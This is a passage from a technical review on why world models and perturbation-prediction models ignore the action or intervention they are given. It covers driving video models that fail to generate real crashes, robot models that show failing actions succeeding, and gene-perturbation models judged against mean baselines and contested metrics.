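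Overlap is poor for dangerous paths. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives several reasons: crashes are rare, nobody can stage them in large numbers on public roads, and the drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts before a crash. The dangerous situations that do appear in logs therefore nearly always end well. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *MiraBench* that robot datasets similarly consist mainly of successful demonstrations, with failures scarce, filtered out or absent. A model can fit such data perfectly while ignoring the action, as the proof about logs with one action per situation showed.

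Planning makes the problem worse. A planner picks the action with the highest predicted value, so it tends to select actions whose value the model overestimates, as Qu, Huang and colleagues explain in *SAFER* (2026). Suppose a model correctly gives 99 sensible paths a value of 0.7 and wrongly gives one reckless path 0.8. The model's average error is tiny, but the planner takes the reckless path.

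### Real accidents without the collision

The survivorship study tested how video models handle real crashes. It used 100 dashcam recordings from the MM-AU collection, all of accidents involving the car that carried the camera. Each model was given one frame from shortly before the impact and the path the car then followed, but no information about how other road users would move. The model then generated 25 frames of video.

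They compared two published models, Vista and GEM, with their own "neutral world model". They trained it on a roughly even mix of routine driving and MM-AU videos, and crashes made up 41% of the training samples. Its loss gave extra weight to the parts of the image that contain road users, because background fills most of the image and would otherwise dominate the loss.

| Share of generated videos with a collision | Vista | GEM | Neutral world model |
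|---|---|---|---|
| Accident scenes, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Collision-free MM-AU clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |

Vista and GEM did no better when the video started one to two seconds before the impact. Long-range uncertainty cannot explain their results at half a second before the impact, because the crash is almost unavoidable by then.

The researchers also sorted the missed collisions by how the generated video avoided them. Most often, the car left its prescribed path, for example by slowing down or stopping. In another common pattern, the other vehicle moved at the same speed as the car, or the whole scene froze, so the gap never closed. These two patterns accounted for nearly two thirds of the 100 scenes for each of the published models. In the remaining misses, the other road user changed course or vanished. In one scene, a van crosses the car's path and the two collide.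 In Vista's video the van disappeared, and in GEM's the car stopped.

When the car in a generated video leaves its prescribed path, the video shows the outcome of a different, safer action. This is a form of the insensitive answer, because the requested path has too little influence on the result.

A model that generated crashes everywhere would also score well on accident scenes, so the false collision rates matter. The neutral world model produced collisions in 8% of 50 collision-free MM-AU clips, and no model exceeded 1% on 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset. But the collision-free MM-AU clips come from before the danger began, so they do not show how often the model turns a near miss into a crash. That is a harder test because near misses look much more like accidents.

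People labelled all the videos with the model names hidden and the order shuffled. The study doesn't report how often the labellers agreed.

Factors other than a better ability to predict danger may have contributed to the 86%. The training and test accidents are different videos from the same collection, so the neutral world model had been trained on footage from similar cameras and of similar kinds of crash. Vista and GEM, both released models, differ from it in architecture, training and sampling settings as well as data. The researchers did not run this test on a version of their own model trained without accidents, which would have isolated the effect of the accident videos.

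The recorded path may also reveal the crash. The frames are about a sixth of a second apart, and the neutral world model receives the path as four positions, at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20. When the video starts half a second before the impact, all four positions are from after the impact. A path that ends abruptly is evidence of a collision, and a model trained on crashes could have learned that association. The researchers smoothed the paths, which would blur such a sign, but did not measure how much it helped.

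Making a model follow a recorded path tests whether it can produce a rare outcome, but not whether it can tell what would have happened on another path.

### Choosing between two paths

Planning is closer to a true intervention, because a planner may propose a path the driver didn't take. The same study tested planning on 200 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from real driving logs. Two driving systems each proposed a path for every scene, and the researchers chose scenes where one path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark and the other below 0.2. The world model generated a video for each path, and a fixed formula scored the videos.

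Choosing at random would give an average score between 0.48 and 0.58, and always choosing the better path would give 0.959. Choosing with Vista's videos scored 0.637, and choosing with the neutral world model's videos scored 0.783. Given how the researchers chose the scenes, these scores imply that Vista's videos led to the better path roughly six times in ten, and the neutral world model's roughly eight times in ten. NAVSIM only approximates an intervention, since other road users in it do not react to the new path.

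The researchers also drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart, at about 2 to 4 metres per second. In each of six trials, they picked five moments before the dummy started to cross and five during the driver's response. The program had to choose between continuing and braking, and the correct choice was whatever the human driver had done.

| Correct choices | Before the crossing | During the response |
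|---|---|---|
| Vista | 100% | 30% |
| Neutral world model | 90% | 100% |
| Always continuing | 100% | 0% |

Vista's choices were only somewhat better than a rule of never braking. Its videos often kept the dummy at a constant distance even though the van was moving forward. The neutral world model made all three of its errors at the last moment before the crossing, when it braked too early. The 60 decisions come from only six drives, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests. The model needed about 23 seconds to generate each video, which is too slow for a moving car.

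### Adding bad driving from a simulator

Simulators can also provide examples of dangerous actions. In *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a video model on about 4 million clips of driving from the web, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM and 88,000 from CARLA, a driving simulator. Some of the CARLA clips come from a competent automatic driver. In the others, the program picked the steering angle and speed at random, so the car sometimes left the road or hit things.

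The CARLA clips make up about 2% of the total, but about half of the clips with a labelled path. The developers hid the path from the network half of the time for NAVSIM clips, but always supplied it for CARLA clips, because the view alone doesn't show that the car is about to swerve off the road.

The developers also trained the network on noisier clips, drawing two thirds of the noise levels from the noisier half of the range instead of the usual 50%. They did this because at low noise levels a network can restore a clip largely by averaging neighbouring frames, without learning how things move.

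The test of the model as a planning aid used 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two driving systems, Transfuser and LTF, failed and the other succeeded. A separate network, trained on CARLA's penalties for bad driving, scored the generated videos.

| How the path was chosen | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always LTF | 47.2 |
| Always Transfuser | 47.7 |
| Vista's videos | 59.2 |
| Average of the two paths | 66.8 |
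| ReSim's videos, no simulated driving in training | 69.7 |
| ReSim's videos | 74.1 |
| Perfect choice | 94.2 |

The two versions of ReSim share an architecture and a scoring network, so comparing them isolates the effect of training data better than comparing ReSim with Vista. Adding simulated driving to the training data raised the score by 4.4 points. The version without it was 10.5 points ahead of Vista, so other improvements account for most of ReSim's lead. Averaging the two paths, which requires no world model, also did better than using Vista to choose between them.

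The simulated clips also made the generated car follow its path more closely on ordinary driving from a dataset not used to train ReSim. The error fell from 1.18 to 0.86, compared with 0.58 for real video and 1.89 for Vista. In a separate study, people who judged videos of inexpert driving preferred ReSim's to the other models' for both realism and how well the car followed the path.

*SAFER* also uses simulated failures, but its model predicts compact summaries of the scene instead of video. Qu and colleagues let partly trained drivers make mistakes in simulation and kept the simulation running until the consequences occurred. They also scripted specific errors, such as staying on the throttle when an expert would brake. At every step, an expert program recorded what it would have done, so the data include both the results of a mistake and its correction. In CARLA, the resulting planner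 completed 95% of its routes on average, more than any other method in the comparison. However, it used a detailed overhead map of nearby traffic that a real car would not have. It also used an explicit penalty for collision risk when planning and continued to learn while driving, so the result does not show how much the simulated failures helped.

### Robots that succeed whatever they do

Just as driving models can leave out a collision, robot models can generate a video in which an action that should fail completes the task. Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias. Their benchmark, *MiraBench*, takes the commands from a successful demonstration and adds one of six errors: a weak grip, an early release, a slip while carrying, a shaking arm, a tilted wrist or an approach that overshoots the object. To weaken the grip, for example, they halve the hand commands from 40% of the way through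 the demonstration. Models that take instructions in words get a description of the same error.

Each model generates one video for the original action and another for the spoiled one. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then compares seven late frames from the two videos. If the object is in the same place or state in most of these frames, the prediction counts as optimistic. The failure-preservation score is the percentage of predictions that do not count as optimistic.

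| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 48.7% |
| The same, after training on GR-1 robot data | 92% | 23.1% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 12.8% |
| The same, after training on GR-1 robot data | 92% | 12.8% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 35.9% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87.2% |

Further training on mostly successful demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo model much better at normal tasks, but the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7% to 23.1%. The larger model was no better at preserving failures than the smaller one. The samples are small, however. The published percentages match fractions of 39 or 40 cases, so the smaller model's decline would be from 19 cases to 9.

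Because the score compares two videos, it measures insensitivity more directly than optimism. A model that fails at both the original and the spoiled action would count as optimistic, while one whose videos vary erratically would appear to preserve failures. This may explain why Wan 2.1, whose videos did poorly on quality and physical plausibility in a pilot study, has the best score in the benchmark. The automatic judge's labels matched human labels in 87.8% of clear cases, but it detected only a third of the optimistic predictions by one commercial model, Happy Horse, so that model's score of 56.4% is probably too high.

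MiraBench also assumes that every spoiled action fails, although nobody carried the actions out. Xu and colleagues carried out similar actions in simulation. Only 14% failed at a severity of 0.4, and 37% failed at 0.6. MiraBench uses a severity of 0.5. The robots and tasks differ, so these rates do not transfer directly, but some of MiraBench's "optimistic" predictions may have been correct.

### Repairing a model with failures that really happened

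In their repair method, CureWM, Xu and colleagues start with a successful demonstration and alter its actions from a chosen moment onwards, using the same six kinds of mistake at several severities. They execute the altered sequence, in simulation or on a real robot, and record whether the task still succeeds. They then train an existing model further on both the failures and the sequences that still succeed, without changing its architecture or loss.

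The main simulation experiments used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts future images and a value for how likely the task is to succeed and how soon. Before repair, the value hardly depended on the action. For a version that controls a two-armed robot, freezing the arms, reversing the action sequence or opening both grippers changed the value by less than 0.01.

The researchers measured three things on actions whose outcomes they had verified:

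- Optimism is the share of failing actions with a predicted value above 0.5.
- The false alarm rate is the share of successful actions with a value of 0.5 or below.
- AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. A model that cannot tell them apart scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

The tests used four groups of tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. CureWM was trained further on the official data plus 242 failures and 580 successes, all from altered demonstrations in the LIBERO-Goal group. The comparison model received the same amount of further training on the official data alone.

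| Task group | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the repaired model distinguishes failures from successes much better, but it also produces more false alarms. The 30% figure is the best of four training runs, which ranged from 30% to 43% and averaged 38%. Most of the demonstrations that the test cases came from also appear, unaltered, in the official training data. Optimism fell from 28% to 11% on the 53 failures that came from new demonstrations, but there were only three such demonstrations.

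AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for weak grips, from 0.57 to 0.78 for early releases and from 0.41 to 0.72 for tilted wrists, but barely changed for the other three kinds of mistake. For tilted wrists, the false alarm rate also rose from 35% to 68%, so the model seems to have partly learned that a tilted wrist means failure, although most tilted-wrist attempts succeeded. When the researchers left one kind of mistake out of training, the improvement only sometimes extended to it. Optimism about early releases still fell, but in one of two test groups, optimism about tilted wrists rose from 58% to 70%.

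The predicted images improved less than the predicted values. On one set of 231 failures, optimism measured from values fell from 73% to 28%, while optimism measured from images fell from 56% to 45%.

### Failures from altered demonstrations and from the robot's own policy

The robot's own mistakes would be an easier source of failures. To compare them with failures from altered demonstrations, the researchers ran the existing policy for 8,000 episodes, which produced 238 failures. They put 140 of these in one training set and 140 failures from altered demonstrations in another, with the same number for each task. Both sets also included the same 580 successes from altered demonstrations, and training lasted equally long.

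| Failures added to training | Mean value, failing actions | Mean value, successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (official data only) | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| The policy's own failures | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| Failures from altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The policy's own failures lowered the values of failing and successful actions almost equally, while the altered demonstrations mainly lowered the values of failing actions. One likely reason is that an altered demonstration starts the same way as a success, so the later actions distinguish the two. The policy's failures differed from its successes from the first step.

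The comparison favours the altered demonstrations, though, because the test cases contain the same kinds of mistake. The two sets of failures also differ in type and timing. A test on new policy failures is needed to show whether the advantage holds for the mistakes a robot makes in normal use.

The successful alterations also seem to reduce optimism. Without them, it was 43% to 49% in two training runs, compared with 30% to 43% for the full method.

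### Results on a physical robot

Xu and colleagues also repaired a video model, Ctrl-World, for a real robot arm that picks up a cup and puts it down elsewhere. They altered 40 demonstrations to get 140 new attempts, of which 107 failed. They counted a prediction for a failing action as optimistic if a fixed image encoder rated its final image as closer to the recorded success than to the recorded failure.

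Across two evaluations, the repaired model wrongly predicted success for 10 of 30 failing actions, compared with 27 of 30 for a model trained only on successful demonstrations. Adding the 24 successful altered attempts to the comparison model's training did not reduce these errors in the first evaluation, which suggests that the improvement required training on failures. But the repaired model still trained on many more distinct recordings, so the larger amount of data may have helped.

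Three volunteers watched generated videos without knowing which model had produced them. By majority vote, they judged that the robot succeeded in 8 of 15 videos of failing actions from the original model and in none from the repaired model. For successful actions, they judged that it succeeded in 3 of 5 videos from the original model and all 5 from the repaired model. The image-based measure had counted 13 of the failing actions as successes for the original model and 6 for the repaired model, so it overstated how often both models showed failing actions succeeding.

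The fix did not carry over to a new object. Predictions for cubes improved after training on failed attempts to pick up a cube, but not after training on failed attempts with the cup.

### Why pessimism is not a repair

A model that gives every action a value of 0.1 has no optimism, but it is as insensitive as one that gives every action 0.9. The repaired model comes close to this on LIBERO-10. It gave a value above 0.5 to only 9 of 359 failing actions (the 2.5% in the table), but also to only 2 of 331 successful ones. As a failure detector, it would flag almost every action, and its AUROC of 0.493 is no better than chance. The model had the same problem before the repair.

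The values are probably low because LIBERO-10 contains long tasks and the training target for a success shrinks by 1% for every remaining step. The target is about 0.5 (0.99⁶⁹) when a success is 69 steps away, so a correct prediction for a more distant success would fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would reduce the false alarms but would not raise the AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold.

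Wrongly labelling successes as failures can make a model too pessimistic. Xu and colleagues trained a model with every altered demonstration labelled as a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. It was less optimistic about the failures in its training data than the model trained on verified labels (10% against 17%), but it gave successful actions a mean value of only 0.147. On new cases, its gap between successes and failures was 0.103, compared with 0.282 for the model trained on verified labels. Developers would create the same problem if they labelled training data using MiraBench's assumption that all spoiled actions fail.

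Better discrimination between good and bad actions has not yet led to better control. Across the LIBERO tasks, the robot succeeded 96.6% of the time after the repair and 96.8% after the comparison training, against 98.7% for the original model, which left little room for improvement. In RoboCasa, a kitchen simulator, one version of the repair quadrupled the average gap in value between original and altered actions, but successful drawer openings fell from 28 to 17 out of 30. Longer training restored most of the lost performance but about halved the gap. Part of the damage came from training the model, which also learns to produce actions, to reproduce failing ones. Using the repaired values to choose among candidate actions brought no statistically clear benefit.

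### Missing coverage, selection and confounding

Vista and GEM's failure to generate collisions in the accident scenes suggests gaps in training data coverage. Confounding cannot explain it, because the test used the path the driver really took. The conditional answer is therefore the right one, and a model that had learned the conditional distribution well would have generated the crash. The models most often avoided a collision by not following the path at all, which also suggests missing coverage.

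The robot results also seem to come from missing coverage. Before the repair, Cosmos Policy gave failing actions a mean value of 0.601 and successful actions from the same starting point a mean value of 0.603. Confounding would normally make a model respond to the action in the wrong way, but this model barely responded to it.

Discarding failed attempts creates a different problem. Suppose a loose grip works 20% of the time and a laboratory keeps only successful demonstrations. Every loose grip in the dataset then ends in success, even though most loose grips fail. This is selection on the outcome, and collecting more data the same way would not correct it. It could be one reason DreamDojo lost failure preservation when it trained on successful demonstrations.

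Confounding is most plausible when a planner considers a path the driver would have rejected. Suppose half of the pedestrians at a crossing are about to stop, and drivers can tell which ones from small signs the camera misses. Drivers continue only when the pedestrian will stop, so continuing never leads to a collision in the recordings. A planner that always continues would hit the other half. Even a perfect conditional model would generate videos in which the pedestrian stops whenever the car continues, which is the same error as the delusions of sequence models.

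Some of the generated videos fit this account. In some accident scenes, the other road user changed course to avoid the car, and Vista's dummy kept its distance from the approaching van. But a model trained without any collisions might produce the same videos, and neither ReSim nor the neutral world model distinguishes between the two explanations. ReSim's random steering adds dangerous actions and removes any link between the action and a driver's hidden knowledge, so its benefit could come from either change.

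Qu and colleagues train their collision predictor so that harder braking never raises the predicted risk, which would help against confounding. Drivers brake hard when they see danger, so braking and crashes occur together in recordings, and a model that learned only this association could predict a higher risk when a car brakes harder.

A direct test for confounding would compare two training sets with equally many dangerous actions, one in which drivers chose those actions and one in which they were assigned at random. The comparison between policy failures and altered demonstrations comes closest to this test, but hidden information probably doesn't explain its result. The policy chose its actions from the same camera images that the world model receives, so it had little information that the model lacked. The small gap after training on the policy's failures is more likely due to having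 too few examples of different actions from the same starting point.

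## Gene-perturbation models that predict the same response for every perturbation

Cell biologists have far more interventional data than doctors or car makers. They choose which gene to switch off, so training on their genetic screens does little to push a model toward the conditional answer. Several prominent models instead came close to the insensitive answer, predicting nearly the same response whichever gene was switched off, and the usual scores did not reveal this.

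### The experiment and the prediction task

In a typical Perturb-seq screen, researchers add guide molecules to a dish of cells. Each guide steers a CRISPR protein to one gene, and the protein cuts, represses or activates it. The researchers then sequence the RNA in each cell, which shows how active thousands of genes were and which guide the cell received. Control cells get guides that target no gene. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after the perturbation. Most of the RNA counts in each cell are also zero. Researchers therefore usually average over the cells that received the same guide.

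A model gets the name of a gene whose perturbation is not in its training data. It must predict the average activity, or expression, of every measured gene after that gene is perturbed. In a variant of the task, it predicts the result of perturbing two genes at once.

The screens are large, but each intervention has few samples. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) uses four screens that each cover more than 2,000 genes. The median number of cells per perturbed gene ranges from 45 to 121 across the screens. Most perturbations also change only a small share of the genes. The remaining genes are not descendants of the target gene or respond too weakly to measure, so the right prediction for them hardly depends on which gene was perturbed.

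This makes it hard to beat a model that predicts the same response for every perturbation. The mean baseline does this by always predicting the average of all the perturbed cells in the training data, so it cannot help anyone choose which gene to target. A model that has learned something about individual genes should do better.

### Seven deep models and four simple rules

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven models. Five of them (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) are foundation models pretrained on atlases of millions of mostly unperturbed cells. The other two are CPA and GEARS. GEARS uses a database of gene functions to extrapolate to new genes. Three of the foundation models were not designed to predict perturbation effects, so the researchers added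 a linear layer to turn their outputs into expression levels.

The first test used leukemia cells in which a laboratory had activated 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other 62 pairs. The researchers compared them with an additive rule, which needs no data on pairs:

prediction for A and B together = average under A + average under B − control average

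All seven models had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. They were also no better at identifying interactions, where the joint effect differs from the sum, than a rule that predicts no change from the control cells. A deep model might have been useful for finding interactions because the additive rule cannot predict them. The data contained 5,035 interactions among 124,000 combinations of a perturbed gene pair and a measured gene.

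For most of the measured genes, scGPT, UCE and scBERT predicted the same expression level regardless of which genes the laboratory had activated. The predictions of GEARS and scFoundation varied, but much less than the measurements.

The second test was about single genes missing from the training data. Here the simple rules were the mean baseline and a linear model:

expression = G W Pᵀ + b

In this formula, b is the mean baseline, G contains ten numbers describing each measured gene, P contains ten numbers describing each perturbed gene, and W is fitted to the data. If W is zero, the model reduces to the mean baseline. None of the deep models consistently beat either this model or the mean baseline.

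The linear model with P taken from a different perturbation screen made the most accurate predictions. Gene descriptions from models pretrained on cell atlases were only slightly better than random ones. We would expect this if observational data do not determine the answers to interventional queries, since an atlas shows which genes are active together but not which of them would respond if another were switched off. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of interventional data, because the screens also resemble the test data in other ways, such as the laboratory methods and, for one of the three test datasets, the cell line.

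Earlier evaluations had used weaker baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* (2023), which introduced GEARS, compared it with a no-change rule, a linear model based on an inferred gene network, and CPA. The no-change rule misses any effect that all perturbations share, and in some screens that shared effect is large.

### How control cells inflate the scores

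*Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) defines systematic variation as the differences from control cells that most perturbations share. In one screen of retinal cells, 46% of the perturbed cells were in G1, the phase before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25% of the controls. This is probably because many perturbations damage chromosomes, and these cells respond by halting division. The choice of genes can also cause systematic variation. If a laboratory perturbs only genes involved in growth, most of the perturbations will affect growth.

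The shared response is real, so a model should predict it. But it doesn't help researchers choose which gene to target. It can also dominate the most common score, Pearson delta, which is the correlation across genes between the predicted and measured changes from the control average.

Suppose every perturbation changes five genes by (+2, −2, 0, 0, 0), and perturbing gene A also raises the fourth gene by 1, so the true change for A is (+2, −2, 0, +1, 0). In a large screen, the mean baseline, which predicts the average change across perturbations, gives about (+2, −2, 0, 0, 0) for A. This prediction has a correlation of 0.95 with the truth even though it contains nothing specific to A.

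Viñas Torné and colleagues tested CPA, GEARS and scGPT on ten datasets from five cell lines. For single genes missing from the training data, the mean baseline had the highest Pearson delta on all ten. For gene pairs in which neither gene had appeared alone in training, simple averaging also beat the best model, GEARS, by 11%.

One measure of systematic variation is the cosine of the angle between each perturbation's change from control and the average change. An average of 1 means that all perturbations push expression in the same direction. The average was 0.76 in a screen focused on one cellular process, 0.32 in a genome-wide screen and 0.41 overall. Across the ten datasets, these averages had a correlation of 0.95 with GEARS's Pearson delta and 0.91 with scGPT's. Ten datasets from six sources are a small sample, but in the retinal screen, discarding perturbed cells until their cell-cycle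 phases roughly matched those of the controls lowered the scores significantly.

*Systema* addresses this by measuring changes from the average perturbed cell. In the five-gene example, the true change for A becomes (0, 0, 0, +1, 0), and the mean baseline predicts no change. With this reference, every method had low correlations for unseen single-gene perturbations, though scGPT's were slightly higher than the others'.

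Another measure, centroid accuracy, is how often a prediction is closer to the measured average for the right perturbation than to the average for another one. The models' average scores were barely higher than the mean baseline's, but scGPT did clearly better on some groups of genes, such as those for ribosomes, which build proteins. It could also partly distinguish perturbations that destabilise chromosomes from those that do not, with an AUROC of 0.73. So scGPT had learned something about particular genes, but too little to noticeably raise most of its scores.

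### Giving more weight to the genes that changed

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 datasets to find out when the mean baseline scores well. They varied eight properties, including the number of cells, the strength of the perturbations and the size of the shared difference from control. The baseline's Pearson delta rose with the shared difference (correlation 0.54). They then changed this difference in two real datasets by moving the control average closer to the perturbed cells or further away, and found correlations of 0.63 and 0.58.

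The baseline's score fell as the number of control cells rose, but changed little beyond about 1,000 cells. *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* (2026) describes a statistical artefact that may be part of the reason. Pearson delta subtracts the same control average from both the prediction and the measurement, so both contain the same sampling error. This shared error can raise the correlation substantially. For example, if three unrelated lists of random numbers have equal variance, subtracting the third from each of the other two gives results with a correlation of 0.5.

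Ordinary squared error does not depend on the control cells, but it can penalize small errors across all genes more than a failure to predict any of the perturbation's effects. Suppose a perturbation changes 25 of 5,000 genes by 1 unit each. The mean baseline misses all 25 changes, so its mean squared error is 25/5,000 = 0.005. Another model predicts every change correctly on average, but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 on all genes. Its mean squared error is 0.01, twice that of the baseline. A model trained on this loss can therefore do well by ignoring the perturbation, as a model can when interventions are rare.

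Mejia and colleagues therefore weight the genes. For each perturbation, they calculate how strongly each gene differs from its level in all the other perturbed cells, using the absolute value of a t-statistic. They rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, square them, and divide by their total so that the weights w add up to 1. If m is the measured average for a gene and m̂ the predicted one, then

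weighted error = Σ w (m − m̂)²

with the sum running over all genes. In the example, if the weight falls evenly on the 25 genes that changed, the mean baseline has a weighted error of 1 and the other model 0.01.

Their second score is a weighted R-squared. Let d be a gene's measured difference from the average perturbed cell, d̂ the predicted difference, and d̄ the weighted average of d. Then

weighted R² = 1 − Σ w (d − d̂)² / Σ w (d − d̄)²

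A perfect prediction scores 1. The mean baseline predicts d̂ = 0 for every gene and can never score above 0, but it can score far below. With two equally weighted genes, it scores 0 if they change by +1 and −1, and −9 if they change by +1 and +0.5. We should therefore compare a model's score with the baseline's score on the same perturbations rather than with a fixed value.

The weighted error can also serve as a training loss. Mejia and colleagues trained GEARS from scratch with either ordinary or weighted squared error. On unseen pairs of genes, the weighted loss reduced the weighted error by a factor of 2.5 and raised the median weighted R² from −0.068 to 0.555. It also brought the variation in the model's predictions much closer to the variation in the measurements.

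Some of this gain is automatic, because training and the test use the same kind of weights. But an unweighted correlation on the changed genes also improved. Both versions used the same architecture and data, so the insensitivity to the perturbation was largely a result of the loss.

The pairs were a fairly easy test, since the model had seen each gene perturbed alone. The improvement was smaller on single genes missing from training. For these genes, the retrained GEARS beat the mean baseline when the test included only the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes.

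### The dispute over metrics

*Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (2025) argues that earlier negative results stem largely from the choice of metric. It examines 13 metrics on 14 datasets and counts a metric as well calibrated if it clearly separates positive controls, which should score well, from negative controls such as the mean baseline. Squared error and Pearson delta often failed this check, while weighted and rank-based metrics passed consistently. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the mean, no-change and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive rule for pairs of perturbations.

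This is compatible with what Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found, because a model can predict the changed genes better than the mean baseline and still have a higher total error if it adds noise to its predictions for the other genes. A researcher ranking targets by their effect on a known pathway can tolerate that noise, but a researcher looking for side effects needs accurate predictions for the other genes too.

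Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025), in *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, object that a score restricted to the most strongly changed genes contains no negative examples. The weighted error includes every gene but gives unchanged genes very little weight. If the model in the example also predicted false changes of 1 unit in 500 unchanged genes, its weighted error would still be about 0.01. They add that centroid accuracy depends on how similar the perturbations are to each other, and that changes from the average perturbed cell are harder to interpret. For training, they favour squared error on highly expressed genes, where noise is less of a problem. They would also like models to predict outcomes such as cell growth directly.

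*The Metric Picks the Winner* (Bisht and Agarwal, 2026) shows how much the metric can matter. Bisht and Agarwal predicted how one type of human cell responds to compounds whose chemical structures differ from all those in the training data. They scored six methods with two sets of weights, one that gives less weight to genes that vary a lot and one from Mejia and colleagues.

| Method | Error, low weight on variable genes | Error, high weight on changed genes |
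|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.1113 | 0.4977 |
| Deep network with information on similar drugs | 0.1123 | 0.5008 |
| Average response to similar drugs | 0.1166 | 0.5105 |
| Linear model, chemical descriptors | 0.1128 | 0.5109 |
| Linear model, chemical fingerprints | 0.1100 | 0.5126 |
| Mean baseline | 0.1155 | 0.5390 |

The linear model on fingerprints ranks first with one set of weights and fifth with the other. The mean baseline does badly with both, so the choice of weights mostly affects which model ranks best, not whether the models appear to have learned anything. The margins are small with both sets, and the best weighted error is only 8% below the baseline's.

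Scores based on lists of significantly changed genes have another problem, which Panagopoulos and colleagues traced to a common shortcut. Many models predict only one average profile per perturbation, and the evaluation software copies it until there are as many rows as real cells. A significance test then treats the copies as independent cells that all agree. With 100 copies and 100 control cells, the test statistic is 7.6 times what a single prediction would give. In their experiments, 67% of all perturbation-gene pairs came out as significant, as did 69% even under the no-change rule, which predicts no effects.

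Precision is the share of a model's predicted genes that really changed. Lengthening the gene lists from 50 to as many as 4,000 genes changed which method ranked highest by precision in 86.7% of comparisons. Rankings by squared error, correlation and overlap between the lists were much more stable.

### Whether a repeated experiment sets a ceiling

To judge how far a model is from perfect, researchers often measure how well some of the experimental data predicts the rest. Mejia and colleagues randomly divide the cells for each perturbation in half and use the average of one half to predict the other. They call this the technical duplicate and treat it as a performance ceiling. Palla likewise calls such positive controls an informative upper bound in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*.

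Bendidi, Kenyon-Dean and colleagues (2026) label the agreement between halves "not a ceiling" in *OCCAM*, and their model exceeded it. In liver cells, the average Pearson delta was 0.372 between the two halves and 0.400 between OCCAM's predictions and the same reference half.

The arithmetic supports Bendidi and colleagues. Each half is a noisy measurement, whereas a prediction can be free of sampling noise. Let S be the variance of the true changes across genes and N the variance of the noise in each half. Then

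correlation between the halves = S / (S + N) = r

correlation between a perfect prediction and one half = √(S / (S + N)) = √r

With r = 0.372, a perfect prediction would score about 0.61. OCCAM therefore predicts slightly better than a repeat of the experiment with the same number of cells, but is far from perfect. The 0.61 is approximate because the noise differs between perturbations and the scoring also subtracts a noisy control average from the prediction.

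Squared error works in a similar way. The squared difference between two halves averages 2N per gene, while a perfect prediction's squared error against either half averages only N. A model whose squared error equals the squared difference between the halves could therefore still halve its error.

In one of the two datasets that Mejia and colleagues used, the duplicate did worse on ordinary squared error than every other method, including the mean baseline, because each half had only 32 cells and averages over so few cells are noisy. When the error was weighted toward the changed genes, the duplicate did best. A duplicate is therefore a useful check on a metric, although its score is not necessarily the best possible. If a metric ranks real measurements below a baseline that predicts the same response for every perturbation, it is a poor guide to whether a model is sensitive to perturbations.

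### The best models of 2026 against the mean baseline

Some models now clearly beat the mean baseline on unseen genes, even when the score uses no special weights. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 600 models, mainly on screens of about 2,000 essential genes in each of four cell lines. Most of the models predict a new gene's effect by averaging the measured effects of the most similar genes, and they differ in how they describe genes. The score was the Euclidean distance between predicted and measured effects over all measured genes.

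The best descriptions came from STRING, a database of protein interactions. In leukemia cells, they closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline and the estimated experimental error. Combining many kinds of description closed the whole gap in two of the four cell lines. Cole and colleagues call this the best achievable performance, but an error estimated from repeated noisy measurements would leave room for improvement.

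Descriptions from models pretrained on gene expression performed worse. Those from scGPT beat the mean baseline, but Geneformer's ranked below it. The ten best descriptions all drew on biological knowledge, such as interaction networks, functional annotations or text about genes. Much of that knowledge comes from earlier experiments, so models using these descriptions had indirect access to interventional evidence.

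The amount of data also mattered. Cole and colleagues also found no clear benefit from foundation models on the smaller leukemia dataset that Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had used for gene pairs, which has only about 100 single-gene perturbations. When they gave the best gene description to three kinds of generative model, including diffusion and flow matching, none predicted the average response better than simple averaging over similar genes. This comparison does not test how well generative models capture differences between cells, and capturing those differences is the main reason to use them.

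The results of the benchmark by Panagopoulos and colleagues also favour simple predictors that use good descriptions of genes. The scores are averages over six datasets and cover only the 50 to 200 genes that changed most.

| Method | Squared error | Correlation with measured changes |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, scFoundation descriptions | 0.118 | 0.52 |
| Linear model, scFoundation descriptions | 0.123 | 0.46 |
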